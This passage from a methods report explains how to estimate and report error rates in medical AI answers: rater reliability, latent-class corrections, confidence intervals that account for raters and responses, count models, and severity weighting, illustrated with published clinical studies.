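### How unreliable ratings inflate a low rate

Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) used simulations to isolate the effect of unreliable reviews. They compared a majority vote of three reviewers with a much more reliable measure, such as 50 reviewers per death. The majority vote could overestimate the rate of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%. They found that substantial overestimates generally arise when the true rate is below 20% and researchers make no statistical adjustment.

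This happens because of borderline cases. Suppose 40% of all physicians would call a certain death preventable. A panel of three, deciding by majority vote, has a 35% chance of wrongly ruling it preventable, while a panel of 50 has a 6% chance. The opposite mistake is just as likely for a death that 60% of physicians would call preventable. But when preventable deaths are rare, many more deaths fall just below 50% than just above it, so the mistakes do not cancel out. The same would apply to a model whose responses contain few clear errors and many debatable statements.

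In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues (2016) combined the 383 American reviews with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. They modelled all the reviewers together and calculated variance components for the five-point ratings of preventability.

| Source of variance | British reviews | American reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between deaths | 27% | 23% |
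| The reviewer's general strictness | 14% | 17% |
| Everything else | 58% | 60% |

Unlike the HealthBench analysis, this model has a term for the case, so the first row gives the proportion of the variance that comes from real differences between deaths. Those differences are what the researchers want to measure, so this proportion is also the reliability of a single review. If one review has reliability R, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). If R is 0.25, three reviews reach 0.50 and 12 reach 0.80, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a decision about an individual death. An estimate for a whole hospital needs fewer reviews per death, because it also averages over many deaths.

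The researchers then estimated how a typical reviewer would rate each death with random variation removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the middle half of the British ratings ran from 3 to 28 before this adjustment and from 7 to 18 after it. Most of the extreme ratings had come from variation between reviews. In each country, about 9% of the original ratings were "probably" or "definitely" preventable, but fewer than 1% of deaths fell into those categories after adjustment.

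This result supports Hayward and Hofer's position more strongly than their own 0.5% does, because it does not depend on how long the patients would have lived. But models of this type usually assume that cases form one smooth distribution, so they would tend to pull estimates for a small group of clearly preventable deaths towards the rest. A model of reviewers' opinions also cannot show that the typical reviewer is right. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues themselves argue against using such ratings to count casualties, and suggest asking reviewers how good the care was instead.

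Unadjusted figures are still common. *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates* reviewed 23 studies and found that the middle half of the estimates since 2008 lay between 3.0% and 6.0% of deaths.

### Estimating the truth without a reference answer

The correction formula requires the raters' sensitivity and false-mark rate, which researchers often don't know. Latent-class analysis estimates both from the pattern of agreement alone. It assumes each case belongs to one of a few hidden groups, such as "has an error" and "has none", and that raters make their mistakes independently within each group. It then finds the group sizes and error rates that best fit the raters' verdicts.

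The method usually needs at least three raters. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for seven unknowns: the true share, plus a sensitivity and a false-mark rate for each rater. Two raters give three numbers for five unknowns, so researchers have to assume some of the values. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had only two physicians.

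Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, applied the method to 480 deaths in Ottawa. Four physicians rated the preventability of each death from 0 to 100, and only 2.6% of their 1,920 ratings were above 50. The analysis nevertheless put 8.4% of deaths in a group labelled "possibly preventable". A physician would rate an estimated 25% of the deaths in that group above 50, and 0.6% of the others. With these figures, the correction formula gives 0.25 × 0.084 + 0.006 × 0.916 = 0.0265, close to the observed 2.6%.

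One adjustment reduced the rate from about 9% to under 1%, and another raised it from 2.6% to 8.4%, mainly because they estimate different things. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated how many deaths a typical reviewer would rate above the cutoff, while Kobewka and colleagues estimated the size of a group of deaths that received higher ratings. Half of the ratings within that group were still 25 or lower, and Kobewka and colleagues conclude that better care would have prevented only a fraction of those deaths. Their estimate of the physicians' sensitivity was also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0% to 32%.

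A related method has produced equally large changes for AI answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman combined their three students' verdicts by majority vote and, separately, with MACE, a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability and the most probable verdict on each answer.

| Problem in the answer | All individual verdicts | Majority vote | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the hospital notes | 7.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% |
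| Uses incorrect or contradictory general knowledge | 3.8% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The MACE estimate can adopt one student's verdict over those of two others with lower estimated reliability, which may be why it found so many more problems. Soni and Demner-Fushman had no clinician adjudicate the disputed answers, so their data do not show which column is closest to the truth. They used the labels mainly to rank 28 AI systems, which is less demanding than estimating how often a system errs. A fourfold difference between two ways of combining the same verdicts is too large to leave out of a publication that reports an error rate.

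### Reporting disagreement instead of removing it

All of these corrections assume that each response either contains an error or does not, and that when raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Many researchers who study human judgement reject this. Borgohain and Mariathas draw on that research to argue that forcing a single correct answer treats clinical uncertainty as error. If two physicians in ten would accept a model's advice, the model may have agreed with a minority of the profession, which is different from recommending a drug that doesn't exist. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the verdicts and reporting results separately for cases on which physicians agree and cases on which they don't.

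Hayward similarly said of his own study that many of the "errors" his reviewers found were differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients, and "not what most would call errors at all". A latent-class model would still assign each of those decisions to a group, and the resulting percentage would look like a precise measure of errors even though the reviewers only had a range of opinions.

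Disagreement among physicians is not necessarily clinically meaningful. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more when information was missing, but not when there was true medical ambiguity. A wrong dose is still wrong if only one rater in five notices it. If a publication reports this as "20% of physicians objected", readers may mistake an overlooked error for a matter of opinion.

The best way to handle disagreement therefore depends on what the raters were judging. When different specialists on Klein and colleagues' committee examined the same record in the two rounds, kappa was 0.66 for whether an adverse event had occurred but 0.03 for whether it had been preventable. The comparison covers only 19 records, but the gap is plausible because the record contains much of the evidence for what happened and there is no agreed definition of "preventable".

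When raters disagree about a dose, a drug interaction or a fact in the patient's record, researchers can look up the answer and use the verified answers to estimate and correct for the raters' mistakes. It is more honest to publish how many raters objected when the disagreement is about how urgently to refer a patient or how many warnings to include. This requires more than two raters per response, because a one-to-one split doesn't show which opinion is unusual.

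## Putting an interval around the average

If a second team repeated a study with new questions and new clinicians, its average would differ from the first, even with the same model and counting rules. The standard error measures how much such averages typically vary. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. If the calculation is right, 95% of intervals made this way contain the mean that an unlimited number of responses and clinicians would give. The interval is far too narrow if researchers count every clinician's reading of a response as a separate observation.

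### Why 300 readings are not 300 observations

Suppose three clinicians each read the same 100 responses, which makes 300 readings. If one response contains a tenfold overdose, all three will probably mark it. Those three marks are evidence about a single response, and none of them would exist if a different question had been chosen. Readings by the same clinician are also correlated. A clinician who expects a long list of warnings will mark extra omissions in many of the 100 responses, and those extra marks would not exist if someone else had been hired.

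The variance components described earlier measure these connections. If each of r raters reads each of n responses,

variance of the mean = response variance / n + rater variance / r + remaining variance / (n × r).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) proves a more general version that also covers tables where some raters skip some responses.

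As an example, the variance components could be 0.10 for responses, 0.01 for raters and 0.20 for everything else. A rater variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so three clinicians' long-run averages might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 errors per response. Raters on real panels can differ by about this much. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three raters judged 54%, 52% and 70% of the same 50 responses appropriate. Those rates have a variance of about 0.01, although some of that is chance.

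With 100 responses and three raters, the variance of the mean is

0.10 / 100 + 0.01 / 3 + 0.20 / 300 = 0.0010 + 0.0033 + 0.0007 = 0.0050,

and the standard error is about 0.071. If the researchers treated the 300 readings as independent, they would divide the total variance of 0.31 by 300 and get a standard error of 0.032. For an average of 0.30, the correct interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44, and the mistaken one from 0.24 to 0.36.

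| Design | Response part | Rater part | Remaining part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 responses, 3 raters | 0.0010 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 responses, 3 raters | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.059 |
| 100 responses, 12 raters | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.045 |

Using ten times as many responses reduces the standard error only from 0.071 to 0.059, while using four times as many raters reduces it to 0.045. Raters account for 3% of the variance in individual readings but two thirds of the variance of the mean, because the formula divides their component by three and the other components by at least 100. With three raters, no number of responses can bring the standard error below 0.058. The physician component in HealthBench is only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, but it would still keep the standard error of a three-physician panel above 0.038.

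The mistaken interval also becomes less reliable as the number of responses grows. In the example, a supposed 95% interval would contain the true mean about 63% of the time with 100 responses and about 26% with 1,000. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of LLM judges when the intervals left out differences between judges and between prompts. In two applications to real data, on safety and political ideology, the simple standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

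Researchers can gain precision by spreading the same number of readings over more clinicians. If 12 clinicians each read 25 of the 100 responses, three clinicians still read each response and the total is still 300 readings, but the rater part falls to 0.0008 and the standard error to 0.050. Studies of LLM judges also support adding raters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that adding a third judge did more to stabilise the ranking of models than doubling the number of test items.

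### A fixed panel or a sample of clinicians

The rater part belongs in the interval only if the claim extends beyond the clinicians who took part. A hospital may want to know how many errors its own three reviewers would find in next month's notes. The raters are then fixed, and only the responses vary. To get the standard error, the researchers average the raters' marks on each response and divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of responses. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.041 and an interval from 0.22 to 0.38. For the earlier table of ten responses, the same method gives a standard error of 0.116. With so few responses the multiplier has to be 2.26 instead of 1.96, and the interval around 0.30 runs from 0.04 to 0.56.

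Philipp and colleagues openly make this limited kind of claim. They calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the 200 questions while keeping all ten physicians, and they describe the result as conditional on the participating panel. This is reasonable if readers notice the condition. But a claim like "clinicians find 0.3 errors per response" is about clinicians in general, so it requires an interval that treats the raters as a sample.

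A narrow interval for one rater can still be misleading. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, had several language models judge the same medical answers. According to one judge, the answers recommended seeing a doctor more often when the patient's message lacked detail; according to another, they did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant. Judging more answers would have made each result more precise but would not have shown which judge was right.

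Treating only three raters as a sample is difficult because three people give little information about how much clinicians vary. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings by three language models. The estimated variance between the models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. If the researchers in the worked example had to estimate the rater component from their own three raters, a standard correction (Satterthwaite's) would raise the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.1, and the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.52. With 12 raters, the multiplier would be about 2.0, and the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.39.

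Kishore suggests that researchers with few raters either report this uncertainty or treat the raters as fixed and limit their claims. Neither option helps if the panel is unrepresentative, because the formula can't detect a habit that all the raters share.

### Counts with many zeros and a few large values

The Poisson distribution is the simplest model for counts. It assumes errors occur independently and at the same average rate in every response, which makes the variance of the counts equal to their mean. These assumptions often fail for medical answers. An easy question may produce no errors, while a wrong diagnosis can lead to wrong treatment, wrong follow-up advice and a missing warning in the same response.

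Suppose one rater finds no errors in 90 responses and three errors in each of the other ten. The mean is 0.30. A Poisson model with that mean would predict about 74 responses without errors and fewer than one with three or more. It would also predict a variance of 0.30, but the observed variance is 0.81. The standard error of the mean is therefore 0.055 under the Poisson model, compared with 0.090 using the observed variance.

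A negative binomial model allows the underlying error rate to differ between responses. It sets

variance = mean + α × mean²,

where α measures how unevenly the errors are spread. When α is 0, the model is the same as the Poisson, and in this example α is about 5.7. *Associations of Insomnia, Fatigue, and Overtime Work With Self‐Reported Medication Errors*, a study of nurses, shows how much the choice can matter. The variance was about 4.5 times what the Poisson model allowed, so its standard errors would have been less than half the right size. The researchers also tried a model with an extra allowance for zeros, but it did not fit better than the negative binomial.

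Researchers can include the number of opportunities for error in either statistical model. *Burnout, depression, and medication errors among family physicians* uses the number of prescribed items, so that doctors don't look worse just because they prescribe more. The equivalent for a language model would be the number of claims in a response.

By itself, a negative binomial model still treats repeated readings as independent. In the earlier example, the total variance was 0.31 and the mean 0.30, so a check for unevenly spread errors would find almost nothing wrong. Yet treating the 300 readings as independent would give a standard error less than half the correct one. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (2026) addresses both uneven spread and dependence. It fits a negative binomial model to 162,395 observations and calculates standard errors that allow for correlation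 between observations of the same doctor.

Mixed models give each rater and each response (or case) its own adjustment. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used one for 864 ratings of 288 answers to questions about diabetes. Its main model has terms for the six raters and the 12 patient cases but none for the individual answer, although three clinicians rated each answer. If one answer is unusually bad for its case, the model therefore treats its three low ratings as three separate pieces of evidence. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* started with terms for reviewer and case, and dropped the case term only after it proved negligible.

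The bootstrap, a resampling method, does not require choosing a distribution for the counts. A computer draws 100 responses at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and draws three raters in the same way. It averages the marks that the drawn raters gave the drawn responses, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Owen showed that this method slightly overstates the uncertainty in large tables, which is safer than understating it. Drawing from the 300 readings individually would again give the mistaken standard error of about 0.032.

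Responses can share a patient as well as a rater. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) kept all ratings of an item together when resampling, then resampled whole patient encounters instead and got similar intervals. But resampling can't make up for a small panel. With three raters, one draw in nine consists of the same person three times.

### Asking the model the same question again

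If researchers collect one answer per question, the response variance of 0.10 combines differences between questions with the model's variation from one attempt to the next. The interval therefore already accounts for the model's variation, but the researchers can't tell how large that variation is.

Separating the variance between questions from the variance between answers to the same question requires several answers to each question, which Wu and colleagues collected through repeated trials in *First, do NOHARM*. Suppose questions account for 0.07 of the 0.10 and answers for 0.03. With five answers per question, the response part of the variance falls from 0.0010 to 0.07 / 100 + 0.03 / 500 = 0.00076. If the three raters read all 500 answers, the standard error falls from 0.071 to about 0.065, but they do five times the work. Adding new questions is usually more efficient. On a multiple-choice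 examination, Messing found that asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls mainly for new questions.

Repeated answers matter more when the claim is about a fixed list of questions. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed list, differences between questions no longer add uncertainty, so the usual standard error is too large. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question, which researchers can estimate only by repeating questions.

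Repeating questions also reveals risks that an average hides. Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked each of their 1,664 questions in two wordings with the same meaning. For 16 questions (about 1%), one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error.

### When nobody finds a severe error

If researchers find no severe errors in 100 responses, the true rate could still be above zero, with an upper 95% limit of about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no severe errors would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. For n responses without a severe error, the limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. Researchers would need about 3,000 such responses to bring the limit down to one in a thousand.

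The n in this rule is the number of responses. If three raters find no severe errors in the same 100 responses, n is still 100 and the limit is still 3%, not 1%. The rule also assumes that the raters notice every severe error. If the panel catches only 70% of them, the limit rises from 3% to about 4.2%.

The usual standard error fails when every count is zero, because the counts don't vary. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, tested two models on five simulated cases. For errors with moderate to fatal potential for harm, they report an average of 0 per case with a standard error of 0 for one model, and 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2 for the other, a difference of one error in total. With only five cases, the true share of the first model's notes containing such an error could be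 as high as 45%, despite its standard error of 0.

Reporting rare errors per rating also leaves it unclear how many answers were flagged. Guo and colleagues found major safety concerns in 3 of 432 ratings of the model's answers, or 0.7%, but those ratings covered only 144 answers. The share of answers that raised a concern was 0.7% if three clinicians flagged the same answer and 2.1% if each flagged a different one.

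### The ward round records for acute poisoning

In the poisoning study, three physicians each assessed 768 records, giving 2,304 readings. Zhu and colleagues compared the three groups of records using one-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them to give a statistic called F. The test's residual degrees of freedom equal the number of observations minus the number of groups.

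Zhu and colleagues report 765 residual degrees of freedom (768 − 3). Entering every reading separately would have given 2,301, so they used one figure per record and did not treat repeated readings as independent. They say they averaged the three physicians' quality scores first, but they do not say how they combined the error marks. The 2.31 errors per record could therefore be an average over raters, a count of distinct errors or an agreed total.

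They do not give intervals for the error averages, but their standard deviations are enough to calculate them.

| Author of the records | Mean errors | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.31 | 1.58 | 0.10 | 2.12 to 2.50 |
| DeepSeek | 2.56 | 1.72 | 0.11 | 2.35 to 2.77 |
| Hospital physicians | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.07 | 1.24 to 1.52 |

These intervals treat the three raters as fixed. The publication does not give each rater's average, so readers cannot calculate how much differences between raters would widen the intervals. If clinicians' averages for such records had a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval for GPT-5.1 would widen to 1.92–2.70. The analysis also treats the 768 records as coming from 768 patients, although each patient supplied three. This affects comparisons between authors but not the interval for any one author.

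Several of the published test results do not match the published data. The means and standard deviations for total errors imply an F of about 44, but Zhu and colleagues report 28.56. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Either value of F would be very unlikely if the three authors made errors at the same rate.

The discrepancy is more serious for severe errors. Zhu and colleagues found records with high potential for harm in 8 of 256 cases for DeepSeek, 5 for GPT-5.1 and 2 for physicians. They report a chi-square of 7.8 and a P value of 0.02, and conclude that such records were significantly more frequent for both models than for physicians. The same counts give a chi-square of about 3.7 and a P value of about 0.16, which is weak evidence of any difference. For the average harm scores, the published F of 0.97 is not significant, but the published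 means and standard deviations imply an F of about 12.6, which would be highly significant.

*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge with five clinicians who each reviewed six of ten hospital cases, giving 30 assessments. The paper calls the resulting agreement coefficients descriptive, and states that "repeated cases and clinicians are not modeled" and that it reports no intervals adjusted for the repetition. This caveat concerns agreement, not an error rate, but it also gives a reason not to treat the 30 assessments as 30 independent cases. No assessment identified any invented content. Thirty independent cases would put the upper limit for the true rate at about 10%, but ten cases put it at about 26%.

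## Weighing errors by severity and by what happens to patients

Mean errors per response counts every error equally. A discharge summary that misdates a clinic visit and one that lists a blood thinner at ten times the right dose each have one error. The wrong date may mean a receptionist has to make a phone call, while the overdose could cause a fatal bleed. To make the average reflect that difference, researchers have to grade each error's severity and weight each grade. The grades are still clinicians' guesses about harm, and only a study that follows patients can show whether they are accurate.

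### Scales of severity

Most of the scales come from patient safety work in hospitals. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes the main ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) each have a scale for harm that a patient has already suffered, running from no harm to death. The Dean and Barber scale, designed for medication errors, grades potential harm when the actual outcome is unknown. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method grades decisions instead of errors, by whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm.

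The answers in a test have usually not reached any patient, so researchers who use the WHO or AHRQ scale have to adapt it from actual to potential harm. This makes grading harder, because a rater can check whether a real overdose left the patient needing a transfusion but has to imagine what would follow from an overdose in a test answer. A pharmacist might refuse to dispense the drug, or the patient might take it for a week and bleed to death. One rater may grade the worst outcome and another the most likely, so researchers need to specify in the written rules which one to use.

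The wording of the grades also leaves room for disagreement. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gives the WHO definitions that clinicians used to grade harmful medical advice. Moderate harm includes symptoms that need "more than minimal intervention", a longer hospital stay, and permanent or long-term harm. Severe harm includes the need for life-saving treatment, a shorter life expectancy, and "major permanent or long-term harm". For lasting harm, only the word "major" separates severe from moderate, and two clinicians could easily disagree about whether it applies to partial hearing loss.

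Omissions are particularly hard to grade because the rater has to imagine what the patient would have done with the missing advice. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used two LLM judges to score harm from omissions and harm from commissions separately for 3,600 responses to 60 clinical scenarios. One judge, which followed a structured procedure, found harm from an omission in 551 cases, and the other gave 477 of those (87%) a score of zero. On a sample of 100 responses, the more lenient judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, so it was not obviously wrong.

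### The value judgement in every weight

Once every error has a grade, researchers can give each grade a weight and calculate a weighted average:

weighted errors per response = (w<sub>1</sub> × mild errors + w<sub>2</sub> × moderate errors + w<sub>3</sub> × severe errors) / number of readings.

The plain mean is a special case in which all three weights are 1. Averaging the scores on a numerical harm scale also implies a set of weights. If a score of 1 means potential inconvenience and 4 means potential permanent harm, adding up the scores treats four inconveniences as equal to one permanent injury, which few patients would accept.

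No calculation can supply the right weights, because they express how much of one harm somebody would accept to avoid another. Wu and colleagues used weights of 1, 5 and 25 for mild, moderate and severe harm in the December 2025 version of *First, do NOHARM*, and 1, 8 and 24 in a later version. To choose the later weights, they tried many combinations and looked for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. This stability is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it isn't evidence that 24 mild errors are as bad as one severe error.

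The change between versions may look minor, but it could reverse a comparison. Suppose that, in 100 responses, one model makes four severe errors and another makes 14 moderate ones. With the earlier weights, the totals are 4 × 25 = 100 and 14 × 5 = 70, so the model with the severe errors looks worse. With the later weights, they are 4 × 24 = 96 and 14 × 8 = 112, so it looks better. (Wu and colleagues did not use simple totals like these.)

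Their main score, a severity-weighted F1, contains a further judgement. It combines precision, the weighted share of the model's recommendations that experts considered appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that the model recommended:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The formula gives precision and recall equal weight. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, and so does a model with the two figures swapped. A doctor who will check the advice might prefer the model with higher recall, since it is usually easier to reject a bad suggestion than to think of a missing one. A patient who will follow the advice without checking it might prefer the model with higher precision.

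Researchers sometimes publish their weights with only a brief justification. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests AI systems that check whether the evidence supports a proposed cancer treatment. Its safety score, out of 100, gives a weight of 0.30 to avoiding false approvals, 0.20 to detecting missing information, and the remaining 0.50 to four other measures. The researchers explain that they weight false approval most heavily because it could lead to harm from an unsupported treatment. Under these weights, a system loses 3 points if its false approval rate rises by 10 percentage points. It can regain them by detecting missing information 15 percentage points more often, but a hospital might reasonably refuse that trade.

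*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) argues that anyone who combines measures into a weighted score should provide evidence for the weights and show that a good result on one measure can't hide a dangerous result on another. The simplest way to meet the second requirement is to publish the number of errors at each severity grade next to the weighted score, which also lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

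### Two models with an average of 0.3

Suppose one rater reads 100 responses from each of two models and finds 30 errors in each set, never more than one per response. All of model P's errors are mild, such as a misdated visit. Model Q makes 26 mild errors and four severe ones, such as a tenfold overdose.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 30 | 26 |
| Severe errors | 0 | 4 |
| Mean errors per response | 0.30 | 0.30 |
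| Weighted 1, 2, 3 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Weighted 1, 5, 25 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
| Weighted 1, 8, 24 | 0.30 | 1.22 |

Both models have the same plain mean and the same share of responses with an error, so a hospital could not tell from either figure that model Q is worse. The weighted averages differ, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the weights. Model Q is 27% worse if severe errors count three times as much as mild ones, and about four times as bad under either set of weights from Wu and colleagues.

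Weighting also makes the average much less precise, because a few errors determine most of it. Model Q's four severe errors account for 100 of its 126 points under the weights 1, 5 and 25. The standard error rises from about 0.05 for the plain mean to 0.49 for the weighted mean, and the 95% interval around the weighted mean of 1.26 runs from 0.30 to 2.22. With 100 responses, even a fourfold difference is therefore only just distinguishable from chance. Because severe errors are rare, researchers need far more responses to compare them than to compare totals.

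Real models with similar error rates do differ in this way, at least outside medicine. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions from eight subject areas to 21 models with downloadable weights, scored each response for severity from 0 to 4, and measured how quickly errors became rarer as severity increased, using a method that seismologists apply to earthquakes. The error rate accounted for only about a third of the variation between models on this measure. Most of the minor errors (71%) were failures to recall a fact correctly, while the largest group of serious errors (39%) were fabrications.

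### Discharge summaries in San Francisco

The study of discharge summaries mentioned at the start supports several different answers to whether the model or the physicians did more potential harm. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, the researchers randomly selected 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo, since superseded, wrote a summary of each stay from the patient's notes, and the researchers compared it with the one the patient's own physician had written.

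Twenty-two physicians reviewed the summaries without knowing who had written them. All of them rated quality, but only the 14 who worked in hospital medicine looked for errors. For each stay, two of these physicians read both summaries and checked them against the full notes. They scored each error's potential harm from 0 to 7 on an adapted AHRQ scale, and gave each summary an overall harm score. Another physician then merged duplicate errors, averaging the harm scores when both reviewers had found the same one.

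The model averaged 2.91 errors per summary and the physicians 1.82, and most of that gap came from omissions (1.75 against 0.86). The model invented content slightly less often than the physicians did (0.23 against 0.31), though chance could explain that difference. The published figures support at least six comparisons, three of which can be calculated from the others: harm points per summary, severe errors per summary and the severe share of all errors.

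| Measure | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Mean harm score per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm points per summary (errors × mean score) | 3.93 | 2.44 |
| Overall harm score per summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Errors scored 4 or more, per summary | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Share of errors scored 4 or more | 2.1% | 2.7% |

A company selling the model could average harm over errors and truthfully write that the model's errors were no more harmful than a physician's. But a critic could average harm over summaries and also be right to write that the model's summaries were more than twice as harmful.

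Harm per error is a poor basis for choosing between them because it ignores the number of errors. A model can even improve its score by making more errors. If GPT-4 Turbo had added one harmless error, scored 0, to every summary, its mean harm per error would have fallen from 1.35 to about 1.00, although no patient would have been safer. Harm per summary does not have this flaw, and it is closer to what matters to patients because each patient leaves hospital with one summary, including all its errors.

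The overall scores are lower than the scores for single errors, partly because summaries without errors lower the overall average but are not included in the average per error. Disagreement between the reviewers probably also contributes to the difference. When only one reviewer noticed an error, its harm score came from that reviewer alone, while the overall average also included the score from the other reviewer, who had seen nothing wrong.

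Both overall scores are below 1, the level the scale describes as potential for emotional distress or inconvenience. That is reassuring about the typical summary, but some individual errors were much more serious. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more, meaning potential for permanent harm, and ten of these eleven were omissions. Only one summary, written by the model, had an overall score of 4 or more. These numbers are far too small to show which author is more dangerous. The reviewers had no clear preference between the two, and rated the model's summaries 3.67 out of 5 for quality and the physicians' 3.77.

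### Counting severe errors or affected patients

Omissions also made up most of the severe errors when Wu and colleagues tested models on 100 specialist consultations. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, made 12,747 ratings, three for each possible action, on a nine-point scale of appropriateness that also grades severity. A 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 7 mild harm. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 mean that taking the action could do severe, moderate and mild harm, respectively.

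In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an immunotherapy infusion but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion after giving her drugs to prevent a reaction. Wu and colleagues present this as an example of a weaker answer.

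Three ratings counted as agreeing if the highest and lowest were no more than two points apart. By that definition, the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 also count as agreement, even though the three physicians would have chosen three different levels of harm. The 95.5% is therefore good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on severity. By a stricter measure, all three ratings were identical or only one differed, by a single point, for 84% of the actions.

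The December 2025 version covered 31 models, and omissions accounted for 76.6% of their severe errors. For comparison, it also included an imaginary adviser who reassures every patient and recommends nothing. This adviser never recommends a harmful treatment but omits everything the patient needs.

| | Severe errors per 100 cases | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always reassuring | 29 | 1 in 3.5 (about 29%) |
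| Worst models | about 40 | 1 in 4.5 (about 22%) |

The worst models made more severe errors than an adviser who reassures every patient and recommends nothing, but their errors affected fewer patients. Which did more harm therefore depends on whether errors or patients are counted. The two counts differ because the models made roughly 1.8 severe errors in each affected case, compared with about one for the adviser.

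The number of cases with at least one severe error is usually a better guide to harm than the number of severe errors, because several errors in one case may all lead to the same injury. If a model fails to order an electrocardiogram for a man with chest pain and also fails to send him to hospital, it has made two severe errors, but both can lead to the same death from a heart attack. The number of errors is more useful to a developer, who has to fix each one, or to a doctor who corrects the advice before using it and could easily catch one omission but miss the other.

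In the later version, which includes results for 2026 models, Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Their main analysis covers 20 recent models and the four tools. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the search tools had the lowest rates. Every model did better than doing nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The equivalent figure for doing nothing in the first version was about 29%, although the numbers of base cases and ratings were the same. The scoring rules probably account for much of the difference.

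A model's rate also depends on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to give complete recommendations, general-purpose models scored better and clinical search tools scored worse. All models scored worse when the researchers added details that should not have affected the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. Wu and colleagues warn that these rates are scores against a list of expert ratings, not estimates of how many patients would be harmed.

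### Fewer errors, but not clearly healthier patients

For an error to hurt a patient, somebody has to act on it, and the action then has to do damage. So, roughly,

patients harmed per response = errors per response × chance that someone acts on the error × chance that acting on it does harm.

Severity scales address only the last of these factors. The best evidence on whether judged errors lead to worse health comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its clinicians made these errors while they had help from a language model, but physicians judged the errors from written records, much as they would judge a model's answers.

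*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. About half of the clinicians, assigned at random, had a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit and showed a red alert when it detected a serious problem. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error.

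| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

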